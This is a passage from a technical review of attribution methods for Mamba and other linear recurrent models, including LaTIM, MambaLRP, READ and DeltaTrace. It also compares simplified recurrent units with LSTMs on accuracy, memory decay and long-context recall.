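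Each $T_i(x_j)$ is a vector that must be reduced to a single score. The simplest version of LaTIM uses the vector's length. Another, ALTI, measures how much smaller the block's output would be without that vector. A third, ALTI-Logit, traces the contributions through all the layers to the score of the predicted word, and is the only version that directly addresses the third premise.

#### Copying and translating

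In their first test, Pitorro and Treviso trained models of 13 million parameters to repeat a string of 50 tokens after a separator. In this task one can guess which input each output depends on, since the seventh copied token, for example, should depend on the seventh token of the source. They evaluated each table of token-to-token scores by its average precision. To compute this, one ranks all the cells from highest to lowest score and, at each correct cell, takes the share of cells so far that were correct. The average of those shares is 1 if all the correct cells come first.

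On Mamba-2, LaTIM with vector lengths reached 0.86, compared with 0.49 for the implicit attention of Ali and colleagues. On Mamba-1, the two methods were much closer, at 0.41 and 0.36, and ALTI exceeded both at 0.47.

The test is only as reliable as its choice of correct answers. The trained models' attributions fell slightly to one side of the expected token, so Pitorro and Treviso counted three neighbouring diagonals of the table as correct. They saw this offset in the same kind of map that the test then scored. Nobody checked it by removing a source token to see which copied token changed.

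For translation, they fine-tuned Mamba models on German–English and French–English text and used the alignment error rate. This compares the strongest links in a table with a reference list of which source word corresponds to which translated word, and runs from 0 for perfect agreement to 1 for none. The ranges below cover both versions of Mamba, two model sizes and three test sets:

| Scores | Taken from | Alignment error rate |
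|---|---|---|
| Implicit attention | best single layer | 0.69–0.85 |
| LaTIM, vector length | best single layer | 0.35–0.52 |
| LaTIM, ALTI-Logit | all layers, traced to the output | 0.60–0.76 |

LaTIM's good results come from one layer, chosen because it matched the reference best. When the scores cover the whole network, LaTIM loses much of its advantage over implicit attention. This counts against the third premise, though the metric may partly explain the result. For example, the verb at the end of a German sentence can help a translation model choose an English pronoun. If the model uses that verb, a faithful trace would count as an error, because no alignment links the verb to the pronoun. The reference links for two of the three test sets also came from another program rather than from people.

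#### Removing the activation

Pitorro and Treviso also removed the non-linearity, as in the additive network of 2017. They continued training a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 model while gradually replacing the SiLU after the convolution with the identity. Each layer's output then splits exactly into contributions from its inputs when the gates and recurrence coefficients are held fixed.

| Model | Average error of the split, layers 0–16 | Layers 32–48 | Alignment error rate | Translation quality (COMET) |
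|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with SiLU | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 83.4 |
| SiLU, same extra training | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 83.6 |
| No activation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 83.3 |

The exact version scored 0.3 points lower on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, than the model that had the same extra training. That loss is small, but its alignment did not improve. The approximation to SiLU therefore does not seem to be what limits these maps.

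#### Retrieving a number

They also applied LaTIM to Mamba-2 models that had to find a number hidden in a long text. With one number in a text of 1,024 tokens, the 370-million-parameter model was right every time. With two numbers, each under its own name, it was right 57.6 per cent of the time, and with four, 33.1 per cent. It did better when the requested number came first: with two numbers, it was right 65.4 per cent of the time when the requested one came first and 47.3 per cent when it came second.

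In one failure, the model answered 4612365 instead of 5661907. LaTIM's map highlighted both numbers, whereas the implicit attention map highlighted words such as "determined" and "mentioned". The LaTIM map fits the error well, since the model evidently found both numbers and picked the wrong one. However, it does not explain why the model picked that one. Kamath and colleagues found the same gap in graphs with frozen attention.

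### MambaLRP: passing relevance backwards

Attribution can also start at the output and work backward. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) adapts a family of methods called layer-wise relevance propagation. These methods distribute the score of the predicted class back through the layers to the inputs as relevance. Each layer must pass on as much relevance as it received, a rule called conservation.

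Their starting point is to multiply each input by its gradient. For a purely linear function, these products add up to the output. In Mamba they do not, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues traced the failure to three places and repaired each one:

- **SiLU.** The gradient includes a term for how the sigmoid inside SiLU responds to the input. They treat the sigmoid's value as a constant, which is also how Wolf and colleagues brought SiLU into the implicit attention table.
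- **The recurrence.** Its coefficients depend on the input, and that too adds unwanted terms. They treat the coefficients as constants, which amounts to the fixed-gate decomposition.
- **The output gate.** Both the gate and the value it multiplies depend on the input, so the product counts twice. For 2 × 3 = 6, gradient times input gives 6 to each factor and 12 in total. They give 3 to each.

With these repairs, the method needs one forward and one backward pass. The relevance scores of the inputs add up to the output score, except for the share due to learned offsets, which can't be attributed to any token. This conservation doesn't guarantee that the scores are right, because a method that assigned all the relevance to the first word of every text would also satisfy it.

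#### Deletion curves

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested the relevance scores with deletion curves. These come from the same kind of masking test that Ali and colleagues ran, but they track the score of the originally predicted class instead of accuracy. With a good ranking, this class score drops early when the most relevant inputs are masked first and late when the least relevant are masked first. Their measure is the area under the least-relevant-first curve minus the area under the most-relevant-first curve.

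On ImageNet images, MambaLRP scored 4.715, compared with 2.676 for the gradient-weighted version of implicit attention and −0.018 for plain gradient times input. On film reviews, with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the three methods scored 1.248, 0.626 and −0.106, respectively.

Deletion curves are useful because they measure what the model does when its inputs change, but they have two weaknesses. A half-masked picture is unlike anything in the training data, so the drop may partly reflect how unfamiliar the input is. The curves also depend only on the order of the scores. If three words have scores of 10, 9 and 1, and these change to 1,000, 2 and 1, the curve stays the same. A deletion test can therefore support a ranking but not the claim that a word accounts for, say, 40 per cent of an answer.

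Leaving out one repair at a time shows which of them matter:

| Version | Film reviews, 130 million parameters | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| All three repairs | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| Without the SiLU repair | 1.943 | 4.618 |
| Without the output-gate repair | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| Without the recurrence repair | 0.577 | 0.144 |

This is perhaps the best evidence for the fixed-gate decomposition. The decomposition ignores how the gates respond to the input, and scores that do the same rank inputs far better than scores that include this response through the gradient. A likely reason is that a gradient describes a tiny change while masking a word is a large one, so a gate's slope at its current value is a poor guide to its value once the word is masked. The result therefore favours fixed gates over gates approximated by their slopes, but it does not compare either with gates recomputed after masking.

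The output gate behaves differently. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also tried holding it fixed, which sends all the relevance through the recurrence. The scores fell to 1.577 and 3.592, below those of the version with no output-gate repair, so some of the inputs' effect on the answer evidently passes through the gate.

MambaLRP and LaTIM each do better on some tests. In Pitorro and Treviso's translation experiments on Mamba-1, MambaLRP's alignment error rate was 0.47 to 0.68. This was lower than that of LaTIM's whole-network version in all six settings, though the closest result was 0.65 against 0.67. In the copying test, MambaLRP did worst of all the methods, with an average precision of 0.22.

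#### A right answer from the wrong sentence

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues show one use of a whole-network trace. They hid the sentence "The pass key is 6300" in a long text and asked a Mamba model for the key. The text also contained the instruction "Pass the key to room 6300". The model gave the right number, but the trace assigned the relevance for its last digits to the room number. A test of accuracy alone would have counted this as successful retrieval. The researchers did not report deleting the room number and asking again, which would have shown whether the model had used it.

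### READ: reading the last state of each block

READ, the video method of Trędowicz and colleagues, stays closest to the original argument for simplified units. Each block of VideoMamba, the classifier they studied, scans the video in two directions, and a special class token comes last in one of them. The state at that token is an exact sum over all the patches of all the frames. READ computes the terms of this sum, passes each one through the block's output gate and last linear map, and measures how much it shifts the score of the predicted class. It then adds up the results over all the blocks.

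#### Normalisation and convolution

The classifier divides the final vector by its size before computing the class scores, so a contribution that only makes the vector longer has no effect on the answer. Contributions measured against the classifier's weights add up exactly to the logit, but they include credit for lengthening the vector. Trędowicz and colleagues instead use the gradient of the normalised score, which ignores length.

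The method averages the gradient over the path along which each block moves the vector, because the blocks move it so far that a single gradient taken at the end would be a poor guide. The median block shifts the vector by 23.8 per cent of its length, and the first block by 97 per cent. With this averaging, the blocks' contributions add up almost exactly to the total change in the normalised score.

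The convolution before the recurrence mixes neighbouring patches, which displaces the map by a little over one patch on average. To correct this, READ distributes each score back to the neighbours in proportion to the absolute values of the convolution's coefficients. When Trędowicz and colleagues kept the signs, which an exact reversal of the convolution would seem to require, the map became less faithful than a random one.

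Across blocks, READ is a first-order approximation. It assumes that later blocks carry forward unchanged what earlier blocks wrote. It also credits each term to the patch at that position, even though the vector there contains material from other patches from the second block onwards. In the example above, this would give word 3 all 10. READ also keeps only the 96 most heavily weighted channels in each block and shrinks patch scores that are inconsistent across blocks and channels. The decomposition inside each block is exact, but the finished map no longer adds up to the class score.

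#### Results against MambaLRP

Trędowicz and colleagues combined deletion with insertion. An insertion curve starts from a fully masked video and restores the highest-ranked parts first, so a good ranking makes the score rise early and the area large. They report the insertion area minus the deletion area. Restoring the top quarter leaves the same picture as deleting the bottom three quarters, so this is the same comparison as that of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, and it has the same weaknesses. For the middle-sized of three models, with masked regions replaced by the average colour of the clip, the results were:

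| What the method ranks | Dataset | Random | MambaLRP | READ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole frames | Something-Something v2 | −0.025 | 0.184 | 0.154 |
| Whole frames | Kinetics-400 | −0.024 | 0.139 | 0.144 |
| Whole frames | COIN | −0.018 | 0.253 | 0.298 |
| Patches within each frame | Something-Something v2 | −0.031 | 0.451 | 0.364 |
| Patches within each frame | Kinetics-400 | −0.029 | 0.536 | 0.433 |
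| Patches within each frame | COIN | −0.032 | 0.564 | 0.467 |

READ is better than MambaLRP at finding the important frames on two of the three datasets, though only slightly on Kinetics-400. With the smallest model, however, MambaLRP is better at finding them on all three. READ is clearly worse at finding the important patches. When the methods rank all patches of all frames together, MambaLRP does better on every dataset and at every model size. READ's practical advantage is its lower memory use. For the largest model, it needs 0.06 gigabytes beyond an ordinary run, compared with 7.01 for a fast version of MambaLRP, and takes about the same time.

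Trędowicz and colleagues also tried the projection that adds up exactly to the logit, leaving the rest of READ unchanged. On Kinetics-400, the score for patches fell from 0.433 to 0.396. As with LaTIM's retrained model, an exact sum did not help find what the network relied on, and here it made the result somewhat worse.

#### The first frame

On Kinetics-400, MambaLRP gave the highest score to the first of the 16 frames in 67.0 per cent of clips and READ did so in 28.0 per cent, compared with 6.2 per cent expected by chance. The scan order explains this preference, because in the direction that ends at the class token, the first frame comes last, just before the readout, and its contribution to the state has had the least time to decay. On the other two datasets, READ scored the first frame highest no more often than chance would explain.

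Whether this is an error depends on the model. If the classifier relies more on the frame it has just scanned, a faithful map should peak there. The insertion and deletion scores for frames on Kinetics-400 were almost the same for the two methods (0.139 and 0.144), even though the frames they scored highest were so different. Trędowicz and colleagues also ran both methods on clips of pure noise, where MambaLRP still gave higher scores to the early frames. But the model scans noise in the same order as any other clip, so this test cannot distinguish a bias in the method from one in the model. READ divides each frame's score by a factor that partly cancels the advantage of being scanned late.

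#### What the output gate carries

In the most telling experiment in *READ*, which has little to do with the paper's maps, Trędowicz and colleagues ran one clip through the model while replacing some of its internal values with those from another clip. They used 40 pairs of clips from each of two datasets, Something-Something v2 and Kinetics-400. When they replaced only the output gates, the model predicted the other clip's class for 88 per cent of the Something-Something pairs and 92 per cent of the Kinetics pairs. When they replaced all the input-dependent coefficients of the recurrence but left the output gates alone, it did so for at most 2 per cent.

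They find this reassuring because READ includes the output gate as a fixed multiplier and so keeps the part that decides the class. But READ treats the gate as given, so no patch gets credit for having set it. If the gates largely determine the prediction, the exact sum accounts for what passes through them but not for how the video set them. MambaLRP sends half the relevance of each product back through the gate. This may be one reason it locates patches better, but nobody has tested this.

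### DeltaTrace: dividing up a measured change

Liang and colleagues hold no gates fixed. Their method, DeltaTrace, starts from a change that they measure:

1. They run the language model on a prompt together with the response it gave, and record the log-probability of that response.
2. They replace all the context tokens they want to explain with the model's end-of-text token, keep the response as it was, and run the model again.
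3. They divide the difference between the two log-probabilities among the replaced tokens, working backwards through every operation.

In the third step, they use secant slopes in place of derivatives. A secant slope is the change in an operation's output between the two runs divided by the change in its input. If the input to a SiLU is 0 in the masked run and 2 in the original, its output rises by 1.76, so the secant slope is 0.88, and multiplying 0.88 by 2 gives back 1.76. Using the derivative at 2, which is 1.09, would give a rise of 2.18.

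Gates need another rule because a gate and the content it multiplies both change between the runs. Say the gate is 0.8 and the content 3 in the original run, and 0.5 and 1 in the masked run. The product falls from 2.4 to 0.5, a difference of 1.9. DeltaTrace multiplies the change in each factor by the average of the other:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{content:}\quad & (3-1)\times 0.65 = 1.3\\
\text{gate:}\quad & (0.8-0.5)\times 2 = 0.6
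\end{aligned}
$$

The two shares add up to 1.9. The gate's share then goes back to whichever tokens changed the gate, so a word can get credit for making the network keep or forget something else. A word can also get a negative score if it made the response less likely. Every operation preserves the total, so the tokens' scores add up to the measured difference in log-probability.

#### Results on Qwen3.5-9B

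Liang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.5-9B, which mixes attention layers with recurrent Gated DeltaNet layers. They compared it with FlashTrace, an earlier method for tracing long responses, on 13 tasks with 1,243 examples. To compute a deletion score, they replaced the highest-ranked tokens with the end-of-text token in 20 steps and measured the area under the resulting curve, where lower is better. They also measured recall, the share of the known evidence (such as the sentence containing a hidden number) that falls within the highest-ranked 10 per cent of tokens. For HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, they counted the examples in which every supporting sentence fell within the top 30 per cent.

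| Task | Recall, FlashTrace | Recall, DeltaTrace | Deletion, FlashTrace | Deletion, DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find 2 values of one key | 60.5% | 83.5% | 0.097 | 0.080 |
| Find the values of 8 keys | 10.7% | 14.6% | 0.370 | 0.403 |
| HotpotQA | 58.3% | 95.8% | 0.215 | 0.147 |
| Mathematics problems | – | – | 0.378 | 0.264 |

DeltaTrace had better recall on all 11 tasks with known evidence and a better deletion score on 9 of the 13 tasks. It did better on 12 of the 13 under a variant of the deletion score that also checks the sizes of the positive scores.

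In the row for eight keys, DeltaTrace found more of the known evidence, but deleting the tokens it ranked highest lowered the response's probability more slowly, so the two kinds of test can disagree. The same happened with two and four keys. Recall measures whether the scores pick out what a person would need to answer, but a model may use something else, such as the format of the question. Recall is therefore closer to a test of plausibility, unless one knows independently that the model used the evidence. Deletion tests the model itself, but here it masks tokens with the same end-of-text token that DeltaTrace uses for its reference run, which may favour DeltaTrace.

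#### The reference and the splitting rule

The scores add up to the actual effect of masking everything at once. If two sentences in a prompt state the same fact, masking either one alone may change nothing, while masking both lowers the response's probability. DeltaTrace divides this joint effect between the two sentences, so neither score predicts the effect of deleting that sentence alone.

The choice of reference also affects how credit is divided and which inputs can get any. In the product above, a reference content of 0 instead of 1 would change the shares from 1.3 and 0.6 to 1.95 and 0.45. A token that is the same in both runs always scores zero. With a reference of zeros, the second input in the two-step example of the twin-gated unit would again get no credit, although processing it erased 85 per cent of the state. A reference of end-of-text tokens is no more neutral than one of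 zeros, because the model learned to react to those tokens in training.

The splitting rule is also a choice. In the example, the shares are 1.0 and 0.9 if the content changes before the gate, and 1.6 and 0.3 if the gate changes first. DeltaTrace's 1.3 and 0.6 are the averages of these, which is a fair way to treat two factors. More than two quantities change together in a Gated DeltaNet layer, so many orders are possible. Liang and colleagues compute the split in one order, repeat it with the two runs exchanged, and average the results. Other averages would also add up to the measured change but would give individual words different scores.

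The attribution rules do not require a linear recurrence. Liang and colleagues also applied them to Qwen3-8B, a Transformer without recurrent layers, and got the best deletion score among seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks. The scores can be carried to the output because the rules cover every operation leading to it, including the weighted sum that forms the state in a linear recurrent network.

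## What simplification costs in accuracy and distant memory

Attribution rules like DeltaTrace's also work on unsimplified networks, so there is little reason to use a simplified unit unless it loses little accuracy or distant memory. The fourth premise is that it loses little, and there is good evidence for this when the comparison is with the LSTM. All the simplified units have trouble retaining information over long distances, but LSTMs have much the same trouble.

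### Removing parts of an LSTM

Levy and colleagues ran the most direct test. They trained an ordinary LSTM and four reduced versions on the same tasks:

- Linear content: the content vector is a linear map of the current input, without the tanh or the previous output.
- Linear content and no output gate: this is the additive network with a tanh on its output.
- Linear content and input-only gates: all three gates remain, but they read only the current input.
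- No gates: this leaves the plain tanh network.

The experiments used existing systems with settings that others had tuned for LSTMs, which put the reduced versions at a disadvantage. The only setting changed was the learning rate for the version without gates in translation, where training otherwise diverged.

Language modelling results are in perplexity. A perplexity of 80 means the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 80 equally likely words, so lower is better. Higher is better for the other tasks in this table. BLEU measures how much a translation overlaps with a human one.

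| Version | Penn Treebank, medium (perplexity) | Penn Treebank, large (perplexity) | Question answering, BiDAF (F1) | Parsing (labelled score) | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 83.9 | 78.8 | 77.5 | 88.05 | 38.19 |
| Linear content | 80.5 | 76.0 | 78.2 | 88.49 | 37.84 |
| Linear content, no output gate | 81.6 | 78.5 | 77.2 | 88.31 | 38.36 |
| Linear content, input-only gates | 83.3 | 82.9 | 76.6 | 87.96 | 36.98 |
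| No gates | 140.9 | 126.1 | 73.3 | 84.61 | 26.52 |

The LSTM scores are averages over five runs, with standard deviations between 0.1 and 0.33. Each reduced version has only one score, so small differences mean little.

Making the content linear improved the language models and did almost no harm elsewhere. Removing the output gate as well made no consistent difference. Cutting the gates off from the previous state did more harm. It lowered the translation score by 1.2 BLEU compared with the LSTM, and it raised the larger language model's perplexity from 76.0 with linear content alone to 82.9. Removing the gates altogether severely damaged performance in language modelling and translation.

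Tracing a state to past inputs as an exact sum requires only linear content, a change that had little effect on accuracy. Gates that depend only on the input would bring each input's contribution closer to its effect, but they reduced accuracy.

The language-modelling columns are also the clearest test, because some of the other systems had additional ways of handling context. In translation, for example, Levy and colleagues replaced only the encoder, which reads the source sentence, and kept an LSTM decoder with attention.

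### Scores of the simplified units

Lee and colleagues compared the perplexity of their additive network with published LSTM results:

| Benchmark | LSTM | Additive, tanh output | Additive, identity output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank, medium | 82.7 | 81.9 | 85.5 |
| Penn Treebank, large | 78.4 | 78.5 | 83.2 |
| Billion Word | 47.5 | 47.9 | 47.2 |

The additive networks had at least a third fewer recurrent parameters than the LSTMs. With a tanh on the output, they matched the LSTMs. With the identity, which passes the weighted sum to the next layer unchanged, they were up to 6 per cent worse than the LSTMs on Penn Treebank but slightly better on the Billion Word Benchmark, which is about a thousand times larger. On Text8, the tanh version scored 1.38 bits per character, while the other recurrent networks in the comparison scored between 1.27 and 1.49.

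Zhang and colleagues put four units into the same translation system:

| Unit | English–German (BLEU) | English–French (BLEU) | Parameters, whole system | Words per second in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 22.96 | 36.95 | 93.3 million | 1,919 |
| GRU | 22.54 | 35.89 | 83.5 million | 1,996 |
| Additive | 22.14 | – | 79.5 million | 2,192 |
| Twin-gated | 22.48 | 36.89 | 67.8 million | 2,518 |

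The twin-gated unit is 0.48 BLEU behind the LSTM on English–German and almost level with it on English–French. A six-layer Transformer had already reached 27.30 on English–German, ten times as far ahead of the twin-gated unit as the LSTM is. This comparison is rough because the recurrent systems were shallow and the Transformer's published score may use a different tokenisation. A Transformer variant scored with the same tokenisation as the recurrent systems reached 26.31.

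A deeper system closed part of the gap, with the twin-gated unit scoring 24.16 on English–German and 38.59 on English–French. The English–French score was slightly above the basic Transformer's 38.10, but a larger Transformer reached 41.80. The shallow twin-gated system also translated four times as fast as the Transformer. So in 2018 the unit was a good replacement for an LSTM, though the LSTM was no longer the best model available.

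Zhang and Sennrich tested their lightweight network on a wider range of tasks, changing only the recurrent unit in each system:

| Task | Measure | LSTM | GRU | Lightweight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | perplexity (lower is better) | 63.78 | 69.09 | 61.26 |
| WikiText-2 | perplexity (lower is better) | 69.78 | 73.37 | 69.91 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | accuracy | 84.27 | 85.71 | 84.88 |
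| Question answering | F1 | 78.98 | 79.15 | 78.83 |
| English–German translation | BLEU | – | 26.28 | 26.26 |
| Named entities | F1 | 89.61 | 89.35 | 88.56 |
| Amazon reviews, positive or negative | error (lower is better) | 4.37 | 4.39 | 4.98 |

The win on Penn Treebank is less impressive than it looks because their own LSTM scored worse than the published LSTM system they adapted, which had a perplexity of 55.97. They attribute the worse score to a change in regularisation.

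The lightweight network did worst on long texts. On all four document classification datasets, with texts of up to 400 words, it made more errors than the LSTM and the GRU. On the Amazon reviews in the table, it made 14 per cent more errors than the LSTM. Zhang and Sennrich conclude that it can handle long-range dependencies, but less well than the more complex units. It had a third fewer parameters than the LSTM, which may explain some of the difference.

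A further simplification, tying the input gate to one minus the forget gate, barely changed accuracy on sentence pairs (84.72 instead of 85.06) but raised perplexity on Penn Treebank from 61.26 to 92.49. When the forget gate also stopped reading the current word, perplexity rose to 169.81, while accuracy on sentence pairs fell only to 83.56. A classification benchmark can therefore fail to show damage that is obvious in language modeling.

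In one of their results, the model that is easier to trace also performed better. The translation variant with an output gate, which unrolls into an exact weighted sum, scored 26.73, higher than both the GRU and the tanh version.

### How fast a weight shrinks

If every later forget gate has the same value, an input's weight shrinks exponentially with distance, and small differences near 1 matter a great deal:

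| Forget gate | Factor after 50 steps | Factor after 500 steps | Steps until the weight halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.005 | about 10⁻²³ | 7 |
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.007 | 69 |
| 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 693 |

A sigmoid gives 0.999 for an input of 6.9, so a network can learn gates this close to 1. Zhang and Sennrich plotted the average weight of each word in an Amazon review as their network read further. The weight of "great" fell much more slowly than the weights of most other words, and the network classified the review as positive. The plot covers only one review, and its weights leave out the tanh in the update.

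Decay affects attribution as well as memory. *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (2025) proves that in a state-space layer, an input's influence on later outputs, measured by the size of the output's derivative with respect to that input, falls exponentially with distance. In Mamba models of several sizes, the logarithm of this influence fell roughly linearly with distance both before and during training, as expected from exponential decay.

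Because untrained models show the same pattern, a map that highlights the last few words partly reflects the design of the layer.

A small weight also doesn't prove that a word was unimportant. The next layer can multiply the word's remaining contribution by a large number, and the word may have acted through the gates as well.

Gates near 1 have a price too, because they preserve everything else along with the word that matters. Orvieto, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences*, derive how large the state becomes. If the inputs are random and independent and each step multiplies the old state by $f$, the average squared size of the state approaches

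$$\frac{1}{1-f^2}$$

times that of a single input. The typical size of an entry is the square root of this, about 2.3 inputs for $f = 0.9$, 7.1 for 0.99 and 22.4 for 0.999. A word read fifty steps ago then amounts to 0.2, 8.5 and 4.3 per cent of the entry's typical size, respectively. For a word at that distance, a gate of 0.999 is worse than one of 0.99, because the extra noise outweighs the extra memory.

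*On the Importance of Gating* (2026) proves a similar trade-off for state-space models that must retrieve a token from their context. Weaker decay preserves more of a distant token but also more interference from other tokens. With no decay, the relevant token competes with every distractor in the context.

A unit whose gates depend on the input can do better than one with these constant gates. It can store one word and then keep the input gate nearly closed, so that little else gets in. But it has to identify the word as important when the word arrives. If the question comes at the end of a long text, a Transformer can still retrieve the answer from the earlier words, whereas a recurrent layer can only use what is left in its state.

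### The theory of fading memory

The simplified units have less non-linearity than an LSTM, but the mathematics suggests that this doesn't limit their memory. Most theorems on what a type of network can approximate start from a class of targets and show that some network comes close to them. *A Brief Survey on the Approximation Theory for Sequence Modelling* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2023) contrasts these with inverse results, which assume that networks of a given type approximate a target well and then deduce what properties the target must have. The main results on memory are inverse results.

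In the linear case, the target output is a sum of all past inputs, each multiplied by a number $\rho(s)$ that depends only on how many steps $s$ ago it arrived. The function $\rho$ is the target's memory. The memory of a stable linear recurrent network with fixed coefficients can only be a combination of fading exponentials. To imitate a memory that fades more slowly, such as $1/(s+1)^{1.5}$, the network has to combine exponentials that decay more and more slowly, which requires coefficients closer and closer to 1. A tiny error during training can then push a coefficient above 1, which makes the influence of old inputs grow instead of fade.

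Wang, Li and Li (2023), in *Inverse Approximation Theory for Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks*, asked whether a tanh in the recurrence removes this limit. They define the memory of a non-linear target by switching on a constant input and measuring how quickly the output stops changing. They prove that, under some technical conditions, this memory must fade exponentially if recurrent networks of growing width approximate the target, the networks' parameters stay bounded, and small changes to those parameters barely worsen the approximation.

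The tanh therefore does not remove the limit. In the experiments, networks typically learned targets with exponentially fading memory in 10 passes through the training data. A target whose memory faded more slowly took 1,000 passes, and even then the solution did not tolerate small changes to its parameters.

This supports the fourth premise, since removing the tanh sacrifices no distant memory. The theorem concerns networks with fixed recurrent weights, though Wang and colleagues say the method extends to GRUs and LSTMs. The theorem is best read as a limit on what such networks can learn reliably. A particular gate can still hold a value for a long time if the inputs keep it near 1.

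As a remedy, they propose computing each coefficient with a formula that cannot produce an unstable value. For example, $\exp(-\exp(\nu))$ lies between 0 and 1 for every $\nu$, so no error in $\nu$ can make old inputs grow.

Stacking layers makes a network more capable but does not stop its memory from decaying exponentially in the long run. Wang and Xue (2023) prove this in *State-space Models with Layer-wise Nonlinearity are Universal Approximators with Exponential Decaying Memory* for linear recurrent layers with non-linear functions between them. They show that such a stack, if wide enough, can approximate any continuous relationship between sequences of a given length.

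Avoiding exponential decay seems to require a different kind of recursion. In *Sessa* (2026), each output includes a weighted combination of all earlier outputs, so a token's influence can fall as a power of the distance. But the layer has to store those earlier outputs, so it loses the fixed-size state that lets recurrent networks run with little memory and computation.

### Linear recurrences on the Long Range Arena

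Orvieto and colleagues found that removing the non-linearity from the recurrence can even help. They used *Long Range Arena* (2020), a benchmark of long inputs on which models train from scratch. In one task, ListOps, a network evaluates nested expressions, such as the maximum of 4, 3 and the smaller of 2 and 3. These expressions have up to about 2,000 symbols, according to *State-Space Modeling in Long Sequence Processing* (2024). In other tasks, the network classifies a picture from a sequence of pixels or judges whether a path connects two points. Path-X has the longest inputs, at about 16,000 steps.

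All the networks had six recurrent layers with non-linear layers between them, and only the recurrence changed. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Recurrence | Pictures | ListOps | Text | Retrieval | PathFinder | Path-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 69.7 | 37.6 | 88.0 | 88.5 | chance | chance |
| tanh | 69.9 | 43.9 | 87.2 | 88.9 | chance | chance |
| Linear | 72.2 | 50.4 | 89.1 | 89.1 | chance | chance |
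| Linear, with later changes | 89.0 | 60.2 | 89.4 | 89.9 | 95.1 | 94.2 |

Removing the non-linearity raised accuracy on four of the six tasks. None of the plain versions did better than guessing on the two path tasks. The last row gives Orvieto and colleagues' results after they changed how they set up and trained the linear network.

One change was to rewrite the recurrence so that each entry of the state updates separately, with a complex number as its coefficient. Another was to set the coefficient's magnitude to $\exp(-\exp(\nu))$, which keeps it below 1. This formula brought accuracy on PathFinder to 93.5 per cent and allowed training to start with magnitudes close to 1. On the picture task, performance without the formula began to fall once the largest starting magnitudes exceeded 0.9, but with it, raising them to 0.99 improved accuracy.

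They also scaled down the inputs by $\sqrt{1-f^2}$ at the start of training, which cancels the growth of the state. Path-X required both this scaling and coefficients that rotate slowly in the complex plane.

The comparison is with ungated tanh and ReLU networks, which are weaker baselines than an LSTM. The result still goes against the common belief that much of a recurrent network's ability comes from its non-linear recurrence.

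These networks are also the easiest to trace within a layer, because their coefficients are fixed. But Orvieto and colleagues attribute much of the networks' ability to the non-linear layers between the recurrent ones, which the exact sum leaves out. Moving the non-linearity out of the recurrence keeps the sum exact for a state within one layer, but the network's inputs still pass through non-linear layers before they reach the output.

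### Recall in current recurrent and hybrid models

Perplexity is a poor measure of distant memory, because nearby words are usually enough to predict the next one. Researchers therefore also hide a fact, called a needle, in a long text and ask the model for it at the end. The RULER benchmark includes several such tests at different text lengths.

Most current recurrent layers keep a matrix rather than a vector as their state. They store a value $v_t$ under a key $k_t$ by adding the product $k_t v_t^\top$ to the state, and retrieve it with a query that resembles the key. Keys that overlap interfere with one another. If the first key is (1, 0) and the second is (0.6, 0.8), then with plain addition, a query equal to the second key returns the second value plus 0.6 times the first.

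The delta rule, which Gated DeltaNet uses, reduces this problem by first erasing what the state returns for the new key:

$$u_t = \alpha_t\,S_{t-1}^\top k_t, \qquad S_t = \alpha_t\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,k_t\,(v_t - u_t)^\top$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is a forget gate, $u_t$ is what the state returns for the new key after this forgetting, and $\beta_t$ sets how strongly the update erases and writes. With $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ both at 1 in the example, the query for the second value returns it exactly. The query for the first now returns only 0.64 of it, plus 0.6 of the second, so the older value is recalled less accurately than the newer one.

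Sun, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FG²-GDN*, compared such layers in models with 1.3 billion parameters. Each model had 18 recurrent layers and 6 full attention layers, and they trained it on sequences of about 8,000 tokens. Kimi Delta Attention gives each row of the state its own forget gate, and their own FG²-GDN+ also gives each entry its own writing strength. These are the percentages of correct answers:

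| Recurrent layer | Test | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | easiest single needle | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Gated DeltaNet | hardest test with many keys | 10.6 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Gated DeltaNet | average of 13 tasks | 61.6 | 51.0 | 42.4 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | hardest test with many keys | 31.4 | 18.2 | 7.8 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | average of 13 tasks | 61.5 | 55.0 | 44.9 |
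| FG²-GDN+ | hardest test with many keys | 30.8 | 19.6 | 4.8 |
| FG²-GDN+ | average of 13 tasks | 67.2 | 61.4 | 48.9 |

The models could find a single obvious needle at any of these lengths, but they failed when the state had to hold many similar items. This pattern fits the analysis of interference better than simple forgetting does. Finer gates raised the average but did not stop the decline. Sun and colleagues trained each model only once, so small differences between the layers may be due to chance.

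Many hybrids use sliding-window attention, which covers only the most recent text and leaves anything older to the recurrent layers. In *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026), adding a window to models with 1.5 billion parameters raised recall on texts of 2,000 tokens by five to nine points. But on one single-needle test, all the hybrids except the one with the paper's new layer did considerably worse than without the window. They reached at most 51.8 per cent at 4,000 tokens, 26.6 at 8,000 and 12.6 at 16,000. The paper takes this as a sign that these hybrids rely little on their recurrent memory. The window probably provides most of what the models need to predict the next word, so training does little to make the recurrent layers remember more.

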